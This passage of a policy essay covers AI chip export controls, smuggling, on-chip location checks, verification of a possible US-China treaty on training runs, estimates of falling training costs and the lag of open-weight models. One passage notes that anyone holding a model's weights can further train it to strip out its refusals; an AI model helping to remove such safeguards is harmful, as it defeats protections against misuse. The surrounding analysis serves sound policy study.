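A "large amount" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

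The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to share work, so it seems to let a customer rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, much as a buyer can split a DNA order. The customer could run many small jobs that way, but would struggle to train one large model on chips that can't exchange data quickly.

Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the operator won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to restricted customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators already serving such customers have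 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts.

The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights. The government had never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on weights among the provisions removed. US officials are thus relying even more on controlling physical chips and doing less to control the weights of models trained on them.

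### When the buyer refuses

The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, shows how much a chokepoint depends on the buyer. In January 2026 the United States began considering H200 sales to China case by case. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold for US use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and chips passing through the country faced a 25 percent tariff. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also lists checks on buyers and protection of American customers' supply among the conditions.

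The US approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but China wanted its firms to use domestic chips and restricted imports. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August China was allowing some deliveries. Each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

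On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or one of the numbers is wrong.

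Chinese companies still wanted the chips even though China refused to import them. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. If that is roughly right, renting chips abroad had become a much larger channel for Chinese companies than licensed sales. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

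### How many chips are smuggled?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth had reached China in three months of 2025. Researchers work from sales advertisements, procurement papers and interviews with traders, who may exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice.

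Even the lowest estimate is about three times the 3,200 H100s needed to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Export controls have probably not kept China from assembling a cluster of that size, though they may still limit how many it has. Smuggled chips are also less useful if they are scattered among hundreds of buyers.

Court cases give better evidence of how chips are smuggled than of how many. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a guilty plea in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Commerce and Justice departments later said they had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list in June 2025*). Those charges are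 allegations until a court rules on them, and the cases provide little evidence about smugglers who went undetected.

The largest investigation to become public concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Its assets reportedly grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion in 2024. Commerce officials opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month.

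BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List, the blacklist it had used against NSO, only in November 2026, after the case had become a political scandal. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. After more than two years, the US government had enough evidence to block further sales but had not publicly established where the chips went.

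Foreign policy also slows enforcement. To avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, the United States held off blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, according to a Reuters report summarised in HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. Blacklisting doesn't always keep chips from the organisations listed, either. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) cites procurement records showing that Chinese universities already on US lists obtained Nvidia chips.

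### Checks built into the chip

Officials could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Suppose a server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

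A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and a missing reply doesn't show whether the chip is broken, unplugged or in China. Even so, the check gives investigators a list of chips to ask about, which is far more than they have now.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that data-centre operators could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it voluntarily, but the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. These checks would not stop a Chinese company from remotely using a chip that is where its licence says it should be.

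Researchers have proposed more ambitious functions for chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware that stops after a set number of operations, works only with a current licence, communicates only with a fixed group of other chips, or runs only approved models. Most of these ideas are not ready for use.

Buyers would have to trust that such a function contained no hidden way to switch off or spy on their chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A check that the United States imposes on exports can work without China's consent, but a treaty would need hardware that both governments accept.

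Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest several ways to build that trust. Governments could jointly review an existing design, or develop a new one and justify every choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. This would help protect each side against a backdoor in the other's processor.

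Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and imaging about one finished device in 1,000. If n devices have been secretly altered, and a close examination always reveals the change, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of detecting at least one altered device is 63 percent if there are 1,000 of them and about 96 percent if there are 3,200, which is enough devices for the 90-day run. If there is only one, the chance is 0.1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a trained model. Chip monitoring is therefore better suited to catching a large secret training run than to preventing model theft.

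### A treaty on training runs, step by step

Mark Daley of Western University in Canada uses a deliberately demanding example to test whether a treaty could be verified. In it, the United States and China would have to declare any training run above an agreed size before it started, and accept monitoring of it. Both could continue developing AI, and each would gain warning of what the other was doing.

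The first step is to take an inventory of chips. New chips are fairly easy to count, because inspectors could watch the few factories that make them and record each serial number. The millions already sold are harder to count, and, as in nuclear accounting, inspectors would not notice if an unrecorded chip went missing. Some countries may soon have partial records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use.

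Developers would then declare large runs in advance, and national law would require them and their cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A secretariat run by both countries would compare the declarations with the inventory, the usage records and outside evidence such as satellite images. If a cluster's records stopped for a month while it kept drawing full power, inspectors could ask about the gap.

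A government could then challenge a discrepancy and request access to the site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes a right to short-notice inspections like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, possibly with a warrant from an international judge approved by the host country. No state has ever used that right under the convention, so negotiators could not assume that governments would use it under an AI agreement. The paper also suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families, which might expose a secret project with no declared chips.

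The last step is responding to a violation. Daley proposes closer inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets, agreed in advance and applied in stages. Speed matters more than severity, because a finding that arrives after the developer has trained and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. A developer with 9,600 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so quarterly visits would be too slow and inspectors would need nearly continuous records.

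### Where to set the threshold

Proposals differ greatly in what they would forbid.

| Proposal | Main obligation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Daley's example (2026) | Declare large runs and accept monitoring; no ceiling | Left to negotiators |
| "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | Prevent training above a ceiling through chip functions, tracking and limits on sales and production | Cites 10²⁵ FLOP per run and 10²⁰ operations a second per cluster as common figures |
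| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Ban large runs, monitor medium ones and restrict some AI research | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring from 10²² FLOP; oversight of clusters above 16 H100s |

The European Union's AI Act already uses a similar threshold. It requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not stop developers from training them.

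Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two figures, 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster of that speed contains about 100,000 H100s and, at 40 percent of full speed, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Smaller clusters could pass it by running longer, so a treaty that covered only clusters of that size would miss most of the ones able to break the limit on training runs.

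Scher and colleagues' draft has the opposite problem. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a wide safety margin. But such a cluster costs only about half a million dollars, and universities and ordinary companies own many of them, so inspectors would have to track an enormous number of lawful users. The ceiling is also about one-twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, so AI companies would have to stop training models close to their current ones.

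Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it, using tests of what models can do. The 2025 draft would instead restrict research into better methods, but that restriction may be harder to verify than the training limit. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half the innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He guesses that outlawing the research would cut it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

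The threshold would also miss gains that need no new training. Daley points out that some models perform better when they do more computation while answering a question, so he treats training compute only as a useful warning sign for the next few years. His example would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, but it is the only one of these proposals that two governments racing each other might plausibly accept.

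### Daley's feedback loop

Even this modest bargain could fail. Coe and Vaynman point out that monitoring can reveal too much. Building on this, Daley argues that in AI, each attempt to fix the problem can make it worse.

A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then cite this doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can spot a forbidden training run in a set of records can also reveal other information. Regular reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools.

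The argument is persuasive as a warning, but Daley has no failed AI treaty to support it, and the loop is not inevitable. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, fear of spying led both sides to accept a lower standard of proof, because their leaders wanted an agreement. Daley accepts that no verification system can make leaders want one. If either government thought a small lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

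His first remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should reveal only the answer to the agreed question, and the inspected country should be able to check what data the equipment collected and kept. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this. During training, each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give a full record of the run to a computer that both sides trusted. That computer would repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would learn whether the run took place as declared, without seeing the model or its data.

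Such a method would work only on chips that inspectors knew about, so it would also need a good inventory. It is largely untested at this scale. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, which is encouraging, but none of the tasks involved a determined state trying to cheat or spy.

Daley also proposes that the two countries test the equipment together before they negotiate. Engineers would try to cheat and to steal secrets, using methods agreed in advance. They would publish how often they succeeded but keep the details private. Anyone who later claimed that the treaty was unverifiable would have to dispute measured error rates. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments negotiated the 1996 test-ban treaty. That work took two decades,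 but Daley wants short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially among laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists.

### What governments and companies promised in 2026

No government has proposed a treaty like Daley's. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees addressed how fast the most advanced models should develop. Such a letter can pressure employers and politicians, but it commits at most the people who sign it.

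On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the system when they met in Washington later that week. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

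Bessent said in November that a new dialogue would also share good practices for testing models before release and keeping people in control of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither side has promised to declare a training run, limit one or admit an inspector. Public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could still be useful under a treaty, since a government that found a discrepancy would need a way to raise it with the other side.

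On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Working with outside auditors might give companies some practice at showing compliance without exposing trade secrets, but the accord does not apply to China or to any company that did not sign.

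Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting chip sales to China.

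At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry had already promised unspecified countermeasures against the new chip rule. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

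## How fast AI capabilities become cheap enough to escape controls

Limits on chips and training runs restrict people who need a great deal of computation, so they can keep a dangerous AI ability out of reach only while it is expensive to build. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. For example, a government may want to know how quickly AI is advancing, or to limit how many rivals can build the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice to engineer smallpox or hack the US power grid.

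Each new leading model tends to cost more to train than the last, so few developers can compete at the frontier. But once one developer reaches a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so a government trying to contain that capability has to watch more people every year.

Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment over time. At first, governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 would shrink to about 100 grams in five years.

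She thinks AI behaves like this imaginary bomb, and that a task often goes from needing a world-class cluster to running on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Her estimate is a rule of thumb, and the measurements give a much wider range.

### How long a compute barrier lasts

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took C₀ operations to train, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of g each year. Suppose also that a control stops only actors able to afford more than C* operations, because smaller ones escape notice. After t years the requirement is C₀/gᵗ. It falls to C* after

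T = ln(C₀/C*) / ln g

years, and from then on an actor too small for the control to catch can train the model.

The time gained by tightening a control grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in C*. Lowering C* tenfold adds 2.1 years if g is 3, but less than seven months if g is 60. It also subjects many more lawful users to the control, which causes more false alarms. The 2025 draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 320 H100s running for 90 days. If g were 6, then after two years, nine H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

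The formula leaves out falling chip prices, which let the same budget buy more computation. If performance per dollar doubled every two years, then with g = 3 a thousandfold gap would close in 4.8 years instead of 6.3, while with g = 60 the time would barely change.

### Estimates of the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the slowest of the main estimates. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95 percent interval 5 to 14 months), or fell roughly threefold a year. The estimate comes from a curve relating accuracy to model size, amount of training data and year, fitted to the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. The study covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not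 the later training that teaches models to reason through problems or follow instructions.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The work came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded it. They assumed that

ability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

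The weak point is k, because its estimate rests on only 12 of Meta's Llama models, in three families. Using one family at a time gives factors of 4, 5 and 20. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1, at which the requirement would not fall at all, to 50.

The fastest estimate is by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises his method. For each level of ability, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement. Each line is based on a handful of models, and one implies an absurd 30,000-fold fall. Scher's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to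 200.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor (g) | Time to close a thousandfold gap | Range implied by the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 6.3 years | 4 to 12 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 3.9 years | 1.8 years to never |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.5 years | 1.3 to 10 years |
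| MIRI, weighted average | Same | 60 | 1.7 years | 1.3 to 10 years |

These studies partly disagree because the 2025 Epoch study left out "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, while Scher included them. For arms control his choice seems right, because a group trying to catch up will use whatever help it can get from existing models. But a single unusual model, or a bad estimate of its compute, can more easily distort his results.

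Several other estimates are around a factor of three or four. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a review revised in February 2026, quotes a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 derived from falling prices. But a guess and a price trend only weakly confirm a training trend.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who co-wrote the 2024 study gives a best guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At the best-guess rate, a thousandfold gap would close in three years, but anything from 21 months to ten years would be plausible. This seems a fair summary of the evidence, but the range is too wide for a government to predict when a control will stop working.

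### Do small actors gain as much?

The formula uses the same g for everyone, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that small actors benefit less. Extrapolating the 2024 study's trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale. They estimated from other research that the remaining improvements added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than 100-fold.

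Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. According to the Epoch AI essay, extrapolating these results to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take more than eight years to close.

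Eight H100s could perform about 10²³ operations in a year, so this is roughly what a well-funded hobbyist or a small terrorist group could manage. If the extrapolation is right, the laptop Toner describes is much further off than she suggests. But the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth as many. They also did not test better training data or later stages of training, and these may together account for much of the recent progress.

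Distillation helps small developers in particular. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which is reasonable here because someone else has already trained it. But Ho and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

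Medium-sized developers now need less compute to reach a given level of capability. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scores 150 and may have taken 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

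About 1,900 H100s could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in 90 days. Kimi K2.5's training used less compute than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act and some treaty proposals, so a company or government could train a model nearly as good as the previous summer's best without crossing the threshold. This would still be too expensive and difficult for a few amateurs, who would need tens of millions of dollars for the chips alone, as well as skilled staff and many trial runs.

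### When someone else pays for the training

A small group doesn't need to train a model if it can get an existing model's weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes and shares them, the compute needed for training is no longer a barrier to having the model. The group therefore has to wait only until comparable weights become available, even if it couldn't have trained such a model itself for years.

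That delay is short. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

Other tests show similar or somewhat longer delays. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

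These figures show how old a closed model is when an open one matches it, but they do not predict when an open model will match today's best closed model. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models improve in a sudden jump, the next lag could be longer.

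DeepSeek's R1 attracted great attention in January 2025 but, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), little economically valuable use. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues considered two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the same coding tasks as the closed models that companies were paying for. Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, roughly 4 to 16 months after Astra's release in September 2026.

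Over the first year or two, publication of a model's weights therefore matters much more than falling training costs. Even if g were 60, the compute needed to reproduce a model would fall only about fourfold in four months. Anyone who can download the weights avoids the training cost completely.

### Could the real delay be longer?

Benchmark scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at other work. An attack on a real network can also take many hours in an unfamiliar system, where a model's small weaknesses add up. The longer lags on cyber tasks and furniture assembly fit this explanation, though two tests are too few to establish it. But even a lag of eight months, twice Epoch's figure, would be far shorter than most estimates of how long a training barrier lasts.

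Running a model also takes hardware. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, because each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. In practice an operator might rent 16, which would cost about $1,150 a day at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. Smaller models need fewer chips, and developers can compress large ones with some loss of quality.

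The hardware requirement matters more for some kinds of misuse than others. Someone seeking advice on growing a virus may need only a few long conversations, which one rented machine can handle. A government that wants thousands of AI agents continuously searching for software flaws needs many chips, so chip controls can still limit the scale of its operations after the weights are public. Competition for chips may raise the cost further. Epoch AI found in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

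Safeguards give less protection once the weights are public. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further to weaken or remove those refusals. The developer can't see this happening or repair the user's copy.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release, so one that a government judged harmless may not stay harmless. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such techniques include further training, better instructions and software that lets a model use other programs. The Epoch AI essay cites estimates that individual improvements of this kind can help a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute.

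The four-month lag depends on companies choosing to publish their models' weights, and they can stop. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI's data list Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an online service. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models but not others. A company may stop publishing because it wants to charge for access, even if no law requires it to stop.

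If every developer kept its most capable models closed and secure, small groups would again have to wait for training to become affordable, which could take years. Toner supports delaying open releases to gain this time, which she calls an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. She does not think governments can contain a given AI capability indefinitely.

A delay also requires cooperation from nearly everyone able to build a comparable model, because one release would end the delay for everyone. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. An American law against publishing such models would not stop these companies from releasing theirs.

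## Proposals for stricter control of access and information

A control that only delays misuse is easy to defend when each misuse does limited damage. Fewer people used methamphetamine in the year after the 1995 closures, which was a benefit even though the trade recovered. Delay is harder to accept if one small group could kill millions of people, because a single successful attack would outweigh all the failed attempts.

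Suppose n groups try, and controls stop each of them with probability s. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − sⁿ.

| Share of attempts stopped | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 65 percent | 99 percent | Nearly certain |
| 99 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 99 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent |

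These numbers are illustrative. Small groups have made few known attempts at mass killing with biological weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo's attempts failed mostly for technical reasons. But cheaper ingredients and better advice from AI would tend to raise n. People who take this possibility seriously want controls that go beyond treaties and trade lists.

### Treating chips like uranium

The fullest plan for AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded a company that prepares AI training data. They expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. Because terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, the plan would use compute security, information security and safeguards on the models to keep dangerous capabilities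 from them.

Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, check tamper-evident camera feeds, and watch owners dispose of obsolete chips so that nobody could secretly resell them. Location checks and other functions built into the chips would support this work.

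Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance, and conclude that chip controls substantially limit what rogue actors can do. But the correlation does not show that a particular dangerous ability will keep requiring a lot of compute to train, and a terrorist group could download a model instead of training one.

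To improve information security, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies limit access to model weights to staff who need it, and that governments help vet employees, including by changing laws that restrict background checks. The measures are meant to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but not a superpower's spies. Stopping such spies could take years and would mean moving staff to isolated sites and dismissing many foreign researchers. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals.

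They consider theft by a rival state less dangerous than publication, because terrorists are far more likely than states to use a biological weapon. This is reasonable, but theft can lead to publication, as it did with the NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers released.

The safeguards apply to models that developers run on their own servers. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities. Governments would test these defences, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes yearly and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. This gives a rich company a strong reason to be careful, but no company could pay damages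 for millions of deaths, and a lawsuit may not reach a developer abroad.

Under this plan, officials would have to monitor chip sellers, data centres, AI company staff and, through the companies, anyone who uses a hosted model. The main drawbacks would be the need for inspectors, slower hiring and delays for honest customers. Suppliers could stop selling chips to a country that refused to track them. But if a country allowed its companies to publish dangerous model weights, the rest of the plan would do little about people who had downloaded them.

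Hendrycks and colleagues think China has reasons to take part. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. The United States and China share a similar interest in keeping terrorists from getting an AI model that could help them make a pandemic virus. They have less shared interest in controlling chips, because the United States also uses chip controls to hold back China.

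### Releasing a model to some people only

Under restricted release, a developer keeps a model's weights private and gives users different levels of access. It might refuse to help a new anonymous account with dangerous virology, but could give much more help to a virologist whose employer and research it has checked. It can also cut off anyone who tries to get around its safeguards.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release in 2026 and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work. As Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe, firms such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but, as Axios reported, reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

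Limiting Mythos Preview to a few organisations protected the software they maintain, which many other people use. But a hospital or small town without access could not use it to search its own systems for flaws. Withholding only some functions, as OpenAI did, lets more people benefit, but it relies on the model detecting dangerous requests, which is hard because attackers and security testers often ask for the same thing.

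Governments can also impose restrictions, but the American attempt in June 2026 went badly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first use of export controls on AI models and access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

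The directive was aimed at foreigners. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department later allowed release to named trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

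Officials also discussed a permanent system, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins prefer voluntary reviews by the government's AI testing centre, at least until Congress acts. They worry that a licensing process with unclear standards would reward companies on good terms with the White House. There is also no agreed test for how much a model would help a terrorist, whereas a drug regulator can ask for trials that measure a medicine's side effects in patients.

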